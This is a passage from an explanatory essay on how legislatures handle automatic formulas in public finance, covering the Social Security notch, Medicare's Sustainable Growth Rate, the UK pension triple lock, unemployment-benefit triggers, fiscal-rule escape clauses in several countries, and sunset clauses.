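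Inflation made the drop much deeper than Congress could have expected. Soon after the 1977 law passed, the trustees forecast that yearly benefit increases would decline from 6.5 percent in 1978 to 5 percent in 1982. They averaged 9.9 percent instead and peaked at 14.3 percent in 1980. Every increase made the old formula more generous to people who were still working under it. In 1994 the system's actuaries calculated how far the new law had reduced pensions for average earners who retired at 65, compared with what the old formula would have paid the same people:

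| Year of birth | Reduction on the 1977 forecasts | Reduction under actual conditions | Actual reduction per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1917 | 10% | 13% | $79 |
| 1919 | 14% | 26% | $191 |
| 1921 | 14% | 29% | $240 |
| 1926 | 14% | 30% | $324 |

Kelley and Humphreys conclude that Congress could have repaired the formula without creating the notch. Ford's bill barred everyone from using wages earned after 1978 in the old formula and let older people switch to the new one. Carter's officials apparently feared that some existing pensioners would gain a windfall by switching, so they removed that option. They still had to count the older group's later wages somewhere, so they allowed those wages in the old formula. This explanation rests on what officials recalled in informal conversations years later.

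The second Hsiao panel had suggested blending the two formulas, with the new one given a weight of 20, 40, 60 and then 80 percent. If the old formula gave a pension of 700 and the new one 500, people born in 1918, 1919, 1920 and 1921 would have received 660, 620, 580 and 540. This spreads the loss over several birth years but costs more than an immediate switch.

Robert Myers, the system's former chief actuary, also warned Congress directly in 1977 that the bill would treat the two groups differently, though he could not tell which would gain. The warning was in an attachment to his testimony, under a title that described it as minor policy changes and drafting points, and Kelley and Humphreys found no sign that anyone followed it up. The tables prepared for Congress covered typical workers at intervals of five or ten years, so they did not clearly show what would happen to people born just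 before and just after the dividing line.

Myers tried again at a House hearing in September 1979, proposing that the older group's new wages count only under the new formula. The actuaries estimated that this would save $34 billion over five years. The Social Security Administration opposed any change, and the American Association of Retired Persons objected to a cut. The old formula remained in use for people born before 1917 as inflation peaked.

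### The complaint and the Commission's answer

Many people born in the notch years saw that friends and neighbours with similar careers received larger pensions. They argued that Congress had singled them out, since people born earlier or later did better. Some also believed that the law had denied them cost-of-living increases or ignored part of their earnings. The National Committee to Preserve Social Security and Medicare supported their demand for higher pensions. Members of Congress introduced more than 100 bills on the issue, including one that would have cost $42 billion over ten years, but none passed.

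In December 1994 the Notch Commission confirmed that many of these pensions were lower, but concluded that they were fair and that Congress owed no remedy. It argued convincingly that later retirees received larger pensions under the same formula because wages had grown. The Commission also corrected the belief about missing earnings. Only the guarantee left out wages earned after age 61, and it applied only when it gave a higher pension than the new formula.

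The comparison with earlier retirees is harder to dismiss. The Commission explained that the older group was overpaid rather than the notch group underpaid. This is a good reason not to extend the error to millions more people, but it does not justify paying two similar workers so differently because their birthdays were two days apart. The dividing line also did not always favour the older person. Kelley and Humphreys give the example of two women who had identical high earnings until 1965, when both left work to care for a parent. The one born in January 1917 received $241.80 a month because the new formula revalued her old wages, while the one born a few days earlier, in December 1916, received $200.40.

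The Commission conceded that Congress probably should have limited the older group's gains in 1977. It considered reducing their pensions, or the growth in them, but decided against it because by 1994 these people were between 78 and 84 and most had relied on the money for at least a decade.

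## Formulas that legislatures overrode: doctors' fees, pensions and unemployment benefits

Congress replaced the 1972 pension formula after five and a half years. The formula for doctors' fees in Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, lasted almost eighteen years because Congress kept voting to override it. When an override ends, the problem returns because the formula still has the same fault. Legislators can remove the fault by amending the formula, but they first have to agree on a replacement.

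If politicians adopt formulas to avoid blame, as Weaver argues, they will probably abandon one when its results bring them more blame than overriding it would. They are therefore likely to override a formula that cuts the income of an organised group. A formula that pays a large group slightly too much may survive longer, because all taxpayers share the cost and few notice it in any single year.

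### Medicare's spending target

Medicare pays doctors a set fee for each service. Hahn and Mulvey (2013) explain in *Medicare Physician Payment Updates and the Sustainable Growth Rate (SGR) System* that this limited the price of each service but not how many services doctors provided or whether they chose more expensive ones. In 1997 Congress added the Sustainable Growth Rate, a formula that adjusted all fees each year to keep total spending near a target. The target was meant to keep this spending roughly constant relative to national income per person.

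The target was also cumulative. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Medicare Physician Payment Updates and the Sustainable Growth Rate (SGR) System* (2014), fees rose faster if total spending over a period was below the target. If spending was above it, later increases shrank or became cuts. Lower fees therefore had to offset any earlier overspending.

Suppose the target is 100 a year, but doctors' services cost 105 at current fees. Congress freezes the fees every year, and doctors keep providing the same services.

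| | End of year 1 | End of year 2 | End of year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target for the year | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Actual spending | 105 | 105 | 105 |
| Accumulated overspending | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Spending allowed next year | 95 | 90 | 85 |
| Fee cut needed to repay everything next year | 9.5% | 14.3% | 19.0% |

After the first year, Medicare has to spend 95 to make up for the extra 5, so fees must fall by 9.5 percent. Once it has made up the excess, fees can rise again to the level that costs 100. If Congress freezes fees for two more years, the necessary cut doubles to 19 percent. A cut of less than 5 percent would still be enough to meet the yearly target, and the rest makes up for past overspending.

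The actual formula gave weight to both the latest year's overspending and the accumulated total, and it limited any cut to 7 percent a year. Because of this limit, each override mainly lengthened the repayment period, which eventually exceeded ten years. From 2006, Congress required Medicare to calculate the fee after each override as if the override had never happened. The Congressional Research Service's *The Sustainable Growth Rate (SGR) and Medicare Physician Payments* (2015) calls the earlier design a "clawback" and the later one a "cliff". Suppose Congress stops overriding after the third year of the example. Under a clawback, fees drop from 100 to 93 in the fourth year and to 86.5 in the fifth. Under a cliff, the cuts that Congress blocked in earlier years take effect along with the new one, so fees fall by the full 19 percent in the fourth year.

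### Seventeen overrides and a repeal

In the first few years, spending stayed within the target and fees rose about as fast as doctors' costs. Spending then exceeded the target, and fees fell by 4.8 percent in 2002. Congress prevented every later cut. Between 2003 and April 2014 it passed 17 overrides, which generally froze fees or raised them by up to 2.2 percent. The overrides lasted from one month to two years.

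Congress needed five laws to cover 2010, and three times that year an override expired before Congress passed the next one. Medicare must wait 14 days after receiving an electronic claim before paying it, so Congress could miss a deadline by up to two weeks before doctors received smaller payments. The third gap lasted longer, from the end of May until 25 June, and Congress had to restore the fees retroactively.

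According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress did not repeal the formula sooner because legislators had no widely supported replacement and repeal looked extremely expensive. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills, must assume that existing law will take effect. Its forecasts therefore included large fee cuts, although Congress had blocked every one since 2003. In July 2012, a ten-year freeze in fees counted as $273.3 billion of extra spending compared with those forecasts. A short override counted for much less, because fees were still due to be cut when the override ended.

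Postponing a cut enlarges the next one only while spending remains above the yearly target. Medicare's actuaries estimated the pending cut at 27.4 percent for January 2012, 26.5 percent for 2013 and 20.1 percent for 2014. The cut shrank because spending on doctors had grown unusually slowly and was below the target for three years. By February 2013 the estimated cost of freezing doctors' fees for ten years had halved to $138 billion. Later that year, the three committees responsible for Medicare approved bills to repeal the formula, one by 51 votes to 0. But they disagreed about whether to offset the cost with savings elsewhere, so Congress passed two more overrides.

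When the last override ended, a 21.2 percent cut in Medicare's payments to doctors technically took effect for services from 1 April 2015 (Twiddy 2015, *Congress races calendar to repeal Medicare pay cut*). The Senate voted 92 to 8 on 14 April to repeal the payment formula (Backer 2015, *Medicare legislation repeals flawed physician payment formula, avoids cuts*), and President Obama signed the law two days later.

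The new law replaced the target with yearly fee changes fixed in the statute, according to the American Medical Association's *History of Medicare Conversion Factor Under the SGR*. For ten years, these changes would be positive or zero. Congress also linked a doctor's payments to measures of performance. Under the old formula, a doctor who avoided unnecessary tests faced the same cut as one who ordered many, so the threat of a cut gave neither much reason to economise.

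The amendment removed the accumulated debt but did not end the yearly votes. The American Action Forum's *Weekly Checkup* describes a later 2.8 percent cut, announced after five years in which doctors had depended on last-minute action by Congress.

### How the triple lock ratchets upward

Under the triple lock, the British government has raised the state pension each April since 2011 by the highest of inflation, average earnings growth, or 2.5 percent. From 1980 the pension had mostly followed prices, which rose more slowly than earnings. Harker (2023) reports in *State Pension triple lock* that the basic pension fell from 26 percent of average full-time earnings in 1979 to around 16 percent in the 2000s.

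A pension that rises each year by the highest of three figures can grow faster than both prices and earnings. Suppose prices rise by 6 percent in one year and 2 percent in the next, while earnings rise by 2 percent and then 7 percent. Over the two years, prices rise by 8.1 percent and earnings by 9.1 percent, but the pension rises by 6 percent and then 7 percent, or 13.4 percent. The pension is then 3.9 percent higher relative to earnings, and no later adjustment reverses this gain. If the two-year pattern repeats over ten years, the gain relative to earnings reaches 21 percent.

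Steady growth has no such effect. If prices rise by 4 percent and earnings by 4.5 percent every year, the pension follows earnings. The cost of the triple lock therefore depends on how much inflation and earnings fluctuate, which is hard to forecast.

Inflation and earnings growth both fluctuated far more after 2020 than the triple lock's designers had expected. According to The Week's *Unpicking the triple lock*, the pension rose by 10.1 percent in 2023 because of high inflation and by 8.5 percent in 2024 because earnings were catching up. Rickman (2026) calculates in *Is the state pension triple lock on borrowed time?* that the pension has risen by 89 percent since 2011, while prices have risen by 60 percent and earnings by 66 percent.

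In July 2025 the Office for Budget Responsibility, the UK's official forecaster, estimated that the triple lock would cost £15.5 billion a year by 2030, three times the original estimate (BBC News, *UK's pension triple lock to cost three times more*). The Institute for Fiscal Studies (2026), a research institute, calculates that state pension spending, at £154 billion a year, is already £16 billion higher than if pensions had followed earnings since 2010. It expects the policy to cost about £20 billion a year in today's money by 2050, but considers anything between £5 billion and £40 billion reasonable.

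In a parliamentary answer, *State Retirement Pensions*, Bell (2025) gave the official long-run assumptions that the triple lock will raise the pension by 4.4 percent a year and that earnings will grow by 3.8 percent. After 50 years, that gap would make the pension a third higher relative to earnings. An ageing population will also raise pension spending, but the Institute for Fiscal Studies attributes over half of the projected increase by the 2070s to the triple lock.

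### The 2021 suspension

The pandemic exposed faults in the pension rules two years in a row. In 2020 average earnings fell, and the law did not let ministers order an increase when that happened. Most state pension rates would have been frozen, so Parliament changed the law to allow a rise of 2.5 percent.

Earnings then rebounded, partly because people returned from furlough, and the official index rose by 8.3 percent. Pensions had not fallen when earnings did, but the triple lock would still have raised them by the full 8.3 percent. The government called the figure "a distorted reflection of earnings growth", and Parliament suspended the earnings link for one year. Pensions rose by 3.1 percent in April 2022, in line with prices.

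A person with a pension of £10,000 received an extra £310 that year instead of £830. The next increase started from the lower amount, so this one-year override left pensions permanently lower than they would otherwise have been. Under Medicare's cliff design, the next fee started from what the formula would have produced without the override, so Congress had to intervene again to preserve the effect of its earlier override.

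A one-time override suited the 2021 problem because the earnings data were only temporarily distorted. It did not remove the ratchet, which comes from the formula and operates even when the data are accurate.

### The plan to amend the triple lock

On 29 September 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced that the government would adjust the triple lock from April 2030. Under the new rule, which his pensions minister describes in *The Future of the Triple Lock* (Bell 2026), the state pension will rise each year by inflation or 2.5 percent, whichever is higher. It will rise by more if needed to keep it from falling below the share of earnings it reaches in 2029/30, which Bell expects to be somewhat over 30 percent.

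In the earlier example, the pension still rises by 6 percent in the first year, which puts it ahead of earnings. In the second year, it rises by only 3 percent, instead of 7 percent under the current rule, because that is enough to match the total growth in earnings. After two years, the pension and earnings have both grown by 9.1 percent.

The pension returns to its target share only if earnings later grow faster than its guaranteed minimum increase. If earnings had risen by 4 percent in the second year instead of 7, the minimum increase of 2.5 percent would have left the pension 2.4 percent above its target. A long period of weak earnings growth could still raise the pension relative to pay. The Institute for Fiscal Studies favours a similar system used in Australia, where pensions follow earnings in the long run but are temporarily protected when inflation is higher than earnings growth.

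Ministers need new legislation for this change. According to Full Fact's *Has the government legislated to ‘adjust’ the state pension triple lock?*, the triple lock itself is only government policy, but the law requires the pension to rise at least as fast as earnings every year. The 3 percent increase in the example would break that law because earnings rose by 7 percent. In October 2026 Full Fact found that the government had not yet introduced a bill. Legal 500's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026) reports that the plan also appeared in that autumn's Budget.

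The size of the savings is in dispute. Bell expects £15 billion a year by 2040 and £50 billion by 2050, in cash terms. Eastern Eye's *Britons could have to wait until their 70s for the state pension* gives the 2050 figure as £30 billion in 2025–26 prices. That is 50% more than the Institute for Fiscal Studies expects the triple lock to cost by then, though it is within the institute's range. The institute welcomed the change but called the £15 billion estimate "very uncertain". The government wants to spend the money on social care. Meakin-Durrant and James report in *Triple lock reform ‘right answer to difficult question’, says Pat McFadden* that the Conservative spokeswoman Helen Whately responded by putting the savings in the mid-2030s at potentially £4 billion a year, against more than £18 billion for the new care service.

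The Resolution Foundation's *What a ratchet* (2026) argues that pensions cannot grow faster than typical earnings forever, because much of the tax revenue that pays for them depends on earnings. It also calls the triple lock unfair, because the state pension has grown at twice the rate of unemployment benefits for working-age people. Supporters reply that the pension is still low by international standards. Steve Webb, who oversaw the triple lock's introduction as minister, has suggested keeping it until the pension reaches a "reasonable" proportion of average earnings. On that view, the disagreement with the government is largely about whether 30 percent is enough.

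The timetable fits Weaver's account of blame. Labour promised to keep the triple lock throughout this parliament, and the next general election must be held before April 2030. Ministers can therefore announce the savings now while pensioners continue to receive increases under the existing rule. The Conservatives oppose the change, so a new government might reverse it before it takes effect. Maynard, a former pensions minister, expects year-to-year politics to keep driving pension increases even under the reformed lock (*Why pensions adequacy risks becoming nobody's problem*, 2026).

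Meanwhile, the rising pension is about to exceed the tax-free allowance, which the government has frozen for years. Charles Stanley's *What is the State Pension triple lock* (2026) projects that the full new pension will rise from £12,548 to about £13,036 in April 2027. Because the pension would then exceed the allowance, the government plans a higher allowance for pensioners whose total income is no more than the full new pension, according to Hargreaves Lansdown's *Autumn Budget 2026 explained* (2026). The higher allowance ends on 5 April 2030. If the main allowance is still frozen then, a new government will have to decide whether to extend the higher one.

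### Unemployment aid and the look-back test

The US Extended Benefits programme gives extra weeks of unemployment insurance to people in states with high unemployment who have used up their ordinary benefits. It is meant to be an automatic stabiliser, a rule that increases public spending in a recession without a new vote. Isaacs (2011) describes two kinds of trigger. Every state must use one based on the insured unemployment rate, which covers workers in the unemployment insurance system. States may add a second based on the total unemployment rate, which also includes jobless people outside that system.

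Both triggers can include a look-back test, which compares current unemployment with the rate in the same period of earlier years. The test limits the extra aid to states where unemployment has recently risen, excluding those where it is always high. It can also end the aid while unemployment is still high after a recession.

Take a trigger that requires unemployment of at least 6.5 percent, and also requires it to be at least 10 percent higher than in one of the two previous years. In an invented state, unemployment jumps from 6 to 10 percent and stays there:

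| Year | Unemployment | Aid with a two-year look-back | Aid with a three-year look-back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | Off | Off |
| 2 | 10% | On | On |
| 3 | 10% | On | On |
| 4 | 10% | Off | On |
| 5 | 10% | Off | Off |

In the fourth year, the two-year test compares 10 percent unemployment with 10 percent and ends the aid, although jobs are as scarce as before. This happens because the formula measures the change in unemployment rather than its level, which mostly determines the need for aid.

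States faced this problem after the 2008 financial crisis. In December 2010 Congress let them compare unemployment with the previous three years instead of two, by applying the test "as if the word 'two' were 'three'", in the statute's words. A state that wanted the longer comparison had to change its own law. The federal government was temporarily paying the full cost of Extended Benefits, so the change cost states little.

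As the table shows, a three-year look-back keeps the aid going for one more year, then fails for the same reason. Congress also made the longer look-back temporary, at first until the end of 2011 and later until the end of 2013, so the two-year test remained in permanent law. A lasting amendment could have dropped the comparison whenever unemployment was above a chosen level. The Congressional Research Service's *Extending Unemployment Compensation* (2011) discusses other possible triggers, including a rise of at least 1 million in the number of unemployed people compared with the same month a year earlier. That test also measures change, so it could switch aid off while unemployment is high but steady.

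From 2008, Congress ran a second programme, Emergency Unemployment Compensation, alongside Extended Benefits. It had a fixed end date, which Congress kept postponing. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Insurance* (2010), lawmakers extended it to the end of February 2010, then to 5 April and then to 2 June. They missed the June deadline and renewed the programme only on 22 July, for about four more months. Unemployed people had to wait for each vote to learn whether aid would continue. A weekly supplement of $25 expired at the end of May, and Congress did not renew it.

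A programme's expiry can be gradual. The Congressional Research Service (2011) explains that, under the dates then in force, nobody could enter the emergency programme or move to its next stage after December 2011, but people already in a stage could collect their remaining payments until June 2012.

Congress again set fixed end dates for the supplements to unemployment benefits that it introduced during the coronavirus pandemic. With a fixed date, legislators have to guess how long a slump will last. Aid can then end too early unless they vote to extend it, or continue after the labour market has recovered. A trigger based on the level of unemployment avoids that guess, but legislators still have to choose the right threshold, and the data have to arrive in time.

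## Escape clauses in fiscal rules

Congress had to pass a new law to block a cut in doctors' fees, and Parliament had to pass one to suspend the triple lock's earnings link. An escape clause authorizes departures from a rule in advance. The best-documented escape clauses belong to fiscal rules, which limit a whole government's yearly deficit, total debt, spending or spending growth. By the end of 2024, 122 economies had at least one numerical fiscal rule, according to *Fiscal Rules and Fiscal Councils* (Alonso, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper.

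A fixed deficit limit can do harm in a crisis. Suppose a country has a gross domestic product (GDP, the value of what it produces in a year) of 1,000, tax revenue of 400 and a deficit limit of 3 percent of GDP. Its government can spend up to 430. If a recession reduces GDP to 950 and revenue to 370, the limit allows a deficit of 28.5 and spending of 398.5. A government that was spending the full 430 then has to cut spending by about 7 percent, just as more people claim unemployment benefits.

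The Business Post's *Pandemic tests resilience and credibility of fiscal rules* (2022) reports that 5 percent of economies with fiscal rules activated escape clauses during the global financial crisis, when many rules did not have one, and that nearly 40 percent did so during the pandemic.

### The parts of an escape clause

*Fiscal Rules, Escape Clauses, and Large Shocks*, an IMF note by Gbohoui and Medas from the start of the pandemic, recommends that an escape clause specify which events permit a suspension, who declares it, how and by when the government returns to the rule, and who monitors the process. It also recommends that governments explain a suspension clearly to the public and to investors.

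The events that trigger an escape clause should be outside the government's control and, if possible, measurable. Typical examples are severe recessions, natural disasters and states of emergency. A numerical trigger is harder to abuse than a general phrase, but it can miss a real emergency. If a clause applies only when GDP falls by 3 percent, it will not help a growing country after an earthquake. Broad wording leaves more room for judgement. Iceland activated its clause after one of its airlines went bankrupt, then extended the suspension through 2025 because of the pandemic.

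The cabinet, the parliament or an international institution may declare the event. In Kenya and Grenada, the government invokes the clause and parliament approves its use. Ireland and Panama also consider the opinions of their fiscal councils, which are independent expert bodies that monitor public finances. Their review resembles the costly audit in Halac and Yared's model, except that a council may have no power to refuse the use of the clause.

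Some escape clauses set no time limit. Among those that do, Alonso and colleagues found that the average limit rose from 1 year in 2000 to 1.7 years in 2024.

The terms for returning to the limit after an emergency determine who pays for the emergency. Suppose a rule allows borrowing of 10 a year, and a government borrows 70 in a crisis. Panama's clause requires the government to return to the limit within three years but not to offset the extra debt. It could borrow 50, 30 and 10 over the next three years, leaving its debt 120 higher than the rule would normally have allowed. Switzerland's original rule requires the government to make up the excess within six years. Even with no further excess, it would have to offset the 60 from the crisis year, so it could borrow nothing for six years.

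Strict conditions on an escape clause may lead governments to avoid using it. Peru suspended its fiscal rule for 2020 and 2021 by decree instead of using its escape clause, which would have imposed conditions on the return to the rule. Panama's clause capped the extra deficit at 2 percent of GDP, so the National Assembly passed a new law allowing more.

### The European Union's general and national clauses

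The EU's fiscal rules set reference values of 3 percent of GDP for deficits and 60 percent for debt. In 2020 the EU activated its general escape clause, which relaxed the required budget adjustments for all member states. It set no end date because nobody knew how long the pandemic would last. The EU later kept the clause active through 2023, this time citing the war in Ukraine.

A 2024 reform gave each EU country its own limit on the growth of net expenditure, which excludes items such as interest payments. The limits follow a plan of four or seven years. A government facing exceptional circumstances can ask for a national escape clause, which lets it exceed its limit. The European Commission assesses the request, and the Council of the EU, made up of national ministers, decides (European Commission, 2025). Under a Council text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the deviation must not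 endanger the country's finances over the medium term, and the Council must set a time limit on it.

In March 2025 the Commission invited all member states to use the national clause for defence. From 2025 to 2028, each can spend up to 1.5 percent of GDP a year above its path. A country that borrowed the full amount every year would add about 6 percent of GDP to its debt. Pench (2025), in *Dilemmas for the EU in deficit-financing of defence expenditure*, calls the cap "legally questionable".

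The Council activated the clause for 15 countries in July 2025, including Poland, Greece and Belgium (To Vima's *EU Council OKs fiscal rules flexibility for Greece, 14 other member states* lists them all). Germany and Austria followed, and Spain became the eighteenth country, as The Brussels Times' *EU grants Spain budget leeway for defence spending amid growing threats* reports. In October 2026 the Commission backed a request from Italy, which then needed Council approval.

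By then the Commission had also widened the clause's purpose. Xinhua's *European Commission backs Italy's bid for defense, energy spending flexibility* (2026) reports that countries may use the clause for measures that reduce dependence on imported fossil fuels, up to 0.3 percent of GDP a year and 0.6 percent in total between 2026 and 2028. This spending counts towards the 1.5 percent cap. However, the EU's economy commissioner said when he announced the plan in June that countries already using the full 1.5 percent could exceed it after a further check of their finances (Çakırtekin, 2026, *EU extends defense fiscal flexibility to energy investments*).

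The European Fiscal Board, which advises the Commission, objected because it feared a repeat of 2022 and 2023, when governments kept broad energy subsidies long after prices had returned to normal. It also argued that granting exemptions whenever governments face political pressure to spend suggests that fiscal policy involves no trade-offs. In 2025 it had already warned that defence flexibility should not become "a backdoor for broader fiscal loosening".

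Belgium's net expenditure is forecast to grow by 3.1 percent in 2027, above its ceiling of 2.5 percent. The Commission still treats Belgium as compliant because the clause allows it an extra 0.7 percent of GDP for military spending, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission sets up debt-and-deficit talks with Belgium for next Spring* (2026). But the Commission also forecasts that, unless policies change, Belgium's deficit will be 5.7 percent of GDP in 2028, the joint highest in the euro area.

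In November 2026 the Commission assessed the draft 2027 budgets of 17 euro-area countries. It found eight compliant and judged Germany and Finland "at risk of non-compliance" (The Brussels Times, *EU forecasts sharp fiscal challenges by 2027, urges action on skills shortages*, 2026). It also expected debt to keep rising relative to GDP across the EU.

### Germany's debt brake

The debt brake in Germany's constitution limits federal borrowing to 0.35 percent of GDP a year, adjusted for the state of the economy. With a GDP of 4,000 billion euros, the basic limit is 14 billion. The Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, can lift the limit for natural catastrophes or unusual emergencies that are beyond the state's control and seriously harm its finances. When it does so, it must also adopt a repayment plan.

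Parliament suspended the debt brake in 2020 and again in 2021. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Second Supplementary Budget Act 2021 is void* (2023), in April 2021 parliament raised that year's authorised borrowing from about 180 to 240 billion euros because of the pandemic, but the government turned out not to need the extra 60 billion. A law that took effect in February 2022 retroactively changed the 2021 budget to move the unused credit to a climate fund for use in later years.

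This arrangement let the government borrow in a later year and count the debt in the year of the emergency. If the fund borrowed 20 billion in 2023, the government would count the sum as debt for 2021, when the normal limit did not apply, and not against the 2023 limit.

After 197 opposition members of the Bundestag challenged the law, the court declared it void in November 2023 for three reasons, each sufficient by itself. Parliament had not adequately shown how the climate spending responded to the pandemic. Emergency credit for one year could not finance spending in later years. Parliament had also passed a supplementary budget for 2021 after that year was over.

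The court left parliament wide discretion to decide how much an emergency requires, but ruled that this discretion narrows as time passes and as the link between the crisis and the spending becomes less direct. A parliament that borrows under the exception repeatedly must explain in more detail why the crisis continues and whether earlier measures worked. This makes each extension harder to justify, without requiring anyone to predict how long a crisis will last.

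The ruling removed 60 billion euros from the fund, but it came 21 months after the law. The court had rejected a preliminary injunction in November 2022. Within two weeks of the judgment, the cabinet agreed to lift the debt brake for 2023 as well. DW's *Germany's cabinet agrees to lift debt brake again for 2023* (2023) reports that the supplementary budget included about 45 billion euros of credit, partly for an energy price cap and flood relief that the government had already paid for. The government could no longer move credit between years, but it could still declare an emergency in November for money it had already spent.

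In March 2025 Germany's parliament amended the constitution so that defence spending above 1 percent of GDP no longer counts towards the debt brake. This exception is lasting, so parliament does not have to declare a new emergency every year. The amendment also lets a separate fund borrow 500 billion euros for infrastructure. The government later appointed a commission to consider a wider reform.

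### Switzerland's repayment account

Switzerland's debt brake sets a ceiling on federal spending. According to *Debt Brake*, an absolute majority in both chambers of parliament can raise the ceiling in extraordinary circumstances. The government records any resulting deficit in an "amortization account" and must bring the account back to zero with later surpluses.

During the pandemic, the Swiss government made 30 billion francs available, far more than it could comfortably recover in the required six years. It proposed a longer deadline, with another four years allowed in special circumstances, and parliament extended the deadline to 2035. Swissinfo reports that the government hoped to repay about 2.3 billion a year, with 1.3 billion from the central bank and about 1 billion from unspent budgets and surpluses. It planned no tax increases or savings programme.

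Repayment has been slow. In 2024 the Swiss Federal Finance Administration credited a surplus of 1,321 million francs to the account but debited 897 million for new extraordinary spending, net of extraordinary income. The shortfall shrank by only 424 million, to 26.8 billion. At that rate, repayment would take 63 years. Meeting the 2035 deadline would require repaying about 2.4 billion a year.

The account's position should improve if extraordinary spending stops. The government plans none for 2027, for the first time in seven years, because it is moving support for people from Ukraine into the ordinary budget, according to the Swiss Federal Finance Administration's *Compliance with the debt brake*. Parliament can postpone repayment again, but it must change the law each time, and the account publicly shows how much the government still has to make up.

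### Colombia's suspension in 2025

Colombia adopted its fiscal rule in 2011 and first used the escape clause in 2020, during the pandemic. In June 2025 the government suspended the rule again, for three years. Asobancaria (2025), the country's banking association, points out that this time there was no external shock.

The decision belonged to CONFIS, a council made up of the finance minister, his two deputies, the heads of planning, public credit and the tax agency, and the president's economic adviser (CARF's *Pronunciamiento N°15* (2025)). The people responsible for the budget therefore also decided whether its limit should apply. They had to consult CARF, the independent fiscal council, but its opinion was not binding, and they suspended the rule over its objection (Finance Colombia's *Petro's Government Suspends Fiscal Rule Despite CARF's Objection* (2025)).

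Colombia's government mainly argued that obeying the rule might force it to shut down. Revenue was disappointing, and 86 percent of its spending, including pensions, was hard to cut. The constraint was real but not sudden, since such commitments build up over many years. The government also did not expect a recession. The finance ministry had just raised its growth forecast for 2025 to 2.7 percent, according to *Colombia fiscal deficit outlook expectedly revised significantly up*, an analysis by the Brazilian bank Itaú.

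With the rule suspended, the government planned a deficit of 7.1 percent of GDP in 2025 instead of 5.1 percent. The deficit would then fall to 6.2 percent in 2026 and 4.9 percent in 2027 before returning to the earlier path in 2028, according to CareEdge Global's *Colombia*. A month after publishing these figures, the government revised them to allow more spending and borrowing in 2026. On 30 July CARF (2025) opposed the increase and found no valid justification for revising the figures so soon.

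Colombia's peso fell on news that the government had suspended its fiscal rule (Invezz, *Colombia authorizes temporary suspension of fiscal rule as public finance worsens*, 2025). In September the IMF (2025) linked the growing deficit and debt to weak private investment and the large interest premium investors demanded on government bonds. It considered the debt sustainable if the government reduced its deficits as assumed, but warned that returning to the rule by 2028 would take substantial effort. The suspension's effect on borrowing costs is hard to isolate because investors could already see the deficit that prompted it.

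### Telling a shock from an inconvenient limit

A foreseeable event can still justify a suspension. Governments can expect recessions and hurricanes without knowing when they will happen, so a rule can name them in advance. Grenada used its escape clause after Hurricane Beryl in 2024. A more useful test than foreseeability is whether the government could have prepared for the cost within its normal budget. Colombia's inflexible spending does not justify a suspension under this test, because the government had years of warning.

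The spending must also respond to the event. Germany's 60 billion euros did not meet this requirement, even though the pandemic was an emergency. The EU's defence clause is better on this point, because the Commission checks the figures afterwards to confirm that the extra spending went to defence.

The defence clause has a different weakness, in that it gives temporary relief for a permanent need that was known in advance. A war is outside a government's control, but EU leaders committed themselves to stronger defence in March 2022, three years before the Commission proposed the clause. The clause ends in 2028, but soldiers' pay and equipment maintenance will continue, so a country that has borrowed to expand its army will then have to raise taxes, cut other spending or ask for more time. For this reason, the Fiscal Board advised countries in 2025 to publish plans for financing the higher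 spending. A permanent need calls for amending the rule, as Germany did, so that voters can judge the merits of the change.

These tests help only if an independent body applies them. In Colombia, the fiscal council could object to the suspension but not stop it. In Germany, opposition members could challenge the law in a court with the power to void it. The EU's arrangement falls between the two. The Commission reviews each request, but when it sent Italy's to the Council, two-thirds of the Council's member governments already had the clause.

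### Whether governments return to their rules

Alonso and colleagues counted the countries with an active escape clause each year:

| | 2010–19 average | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries with an active clause | 1.6 | 52 | 48 | 38 | 36 | 10 |

These figures support the view that suspending the rules saved them. Governments rarely used escape clauses before 2020, used them widely in a severe crisis and mostly stopped within four years. The clauses let them support households and firms without repealing their fiscal rules or openly breaking them. However, the sharp fall in 2024 is weaker evidence than it looks, because it probably reflects the end of the EU's general clause, a single decision that affected 27 countries.

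Borrowing can also stay above the limit after a suspension ends. Five years after the pandemic began, deficits still exceeded the limits in about 40 percent of advanced economies and 60 percent of emerging and developing ones, typically by 2 to 2.5 percent of GDP. More than two-thirds of countries with fiscal rules changed them between 2020 and 2024, and nearly half loosened their targets. The governments of the West African Economic and Monetary Union suspended their shared rules in April 2020. The agreement containing the rules then expired, and the members have not formally reinstated it.

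Alonso and colleagues also estimated that, on average, 58 percent of an excessive deficit remains after one year. An excess of 1.9 percent of GDP would fall to 1.1 percent after one year and 0.2 percent after four. For excessive debt, 87 percent remains after one year, so a quarter would remain after ten. These estimates may be too optimistic, because they measure how quickly a country returns to its usual distance from its limit, and that usual position may itself breach the limit.

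Escape clauses cannot fully explain why fiscal rules failed to constrain governments, because many governments were already exceeding their limits. Between 2009 and 2019, when few clauses were active, about 60 percent of advanced economies and 40 percent of emerging and developing ones did not comply with their debt rules. Critics who blame the clauses have to show that governments would otherwise have complied. A stronger criticism is that many clauses let a government suspend a rule without requiring a plan for returning to it.

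A correction mechanism, which specifies in advance what a government must do after exceeding its limit, may help. Alonso and colleagues cite a study that compared countries adopting such mechanisms with a statistically constructed comparison group. A year after adoption, the extra interest investors demanded on the adopters' debt was about 0.75 percentage points lower. Countries that adopt these mechanisms may differ from others in ways the comparison misses, but the result suggests investors value a credible plan for returning to the limit. In 2024, only about 40 percent of countries with fiscal rules had a correction mechanism.

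## Sunset clauses and scheduled re-authorisation

A rule with a sunset clause expires on a set date unless its supporters win a renewal vote, which they could otherwise have avoided. This differs from an escape clause, which suspends a rule that later resumes. *Temporary Legislation* (Gersen, 2007) reports that most American colonial legislatures already had standing committees on the renewal of temporary laws by the mid-1770s.

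### Who gains when inaction ends a rule

In the first US Congress, some members thought that a new import tax needed no expiry date because a later Congress could always repeal it. Elbridge Gerry replied that the president or a single chamber could block a repeal. An expiry date turns this power around. Suppose a law needs the consent of three voters (the House, the Senate and the president), and ignore Congress's power to override a veto:

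| How many of the three want the rule to end | Rule without an expiry date | Rule with an expiry date |
|---|---|---|
| None | Continues | Continues |
| One | Continues | Ends |
| Two | Continues | Ends |
| All three | Ends | Ends |

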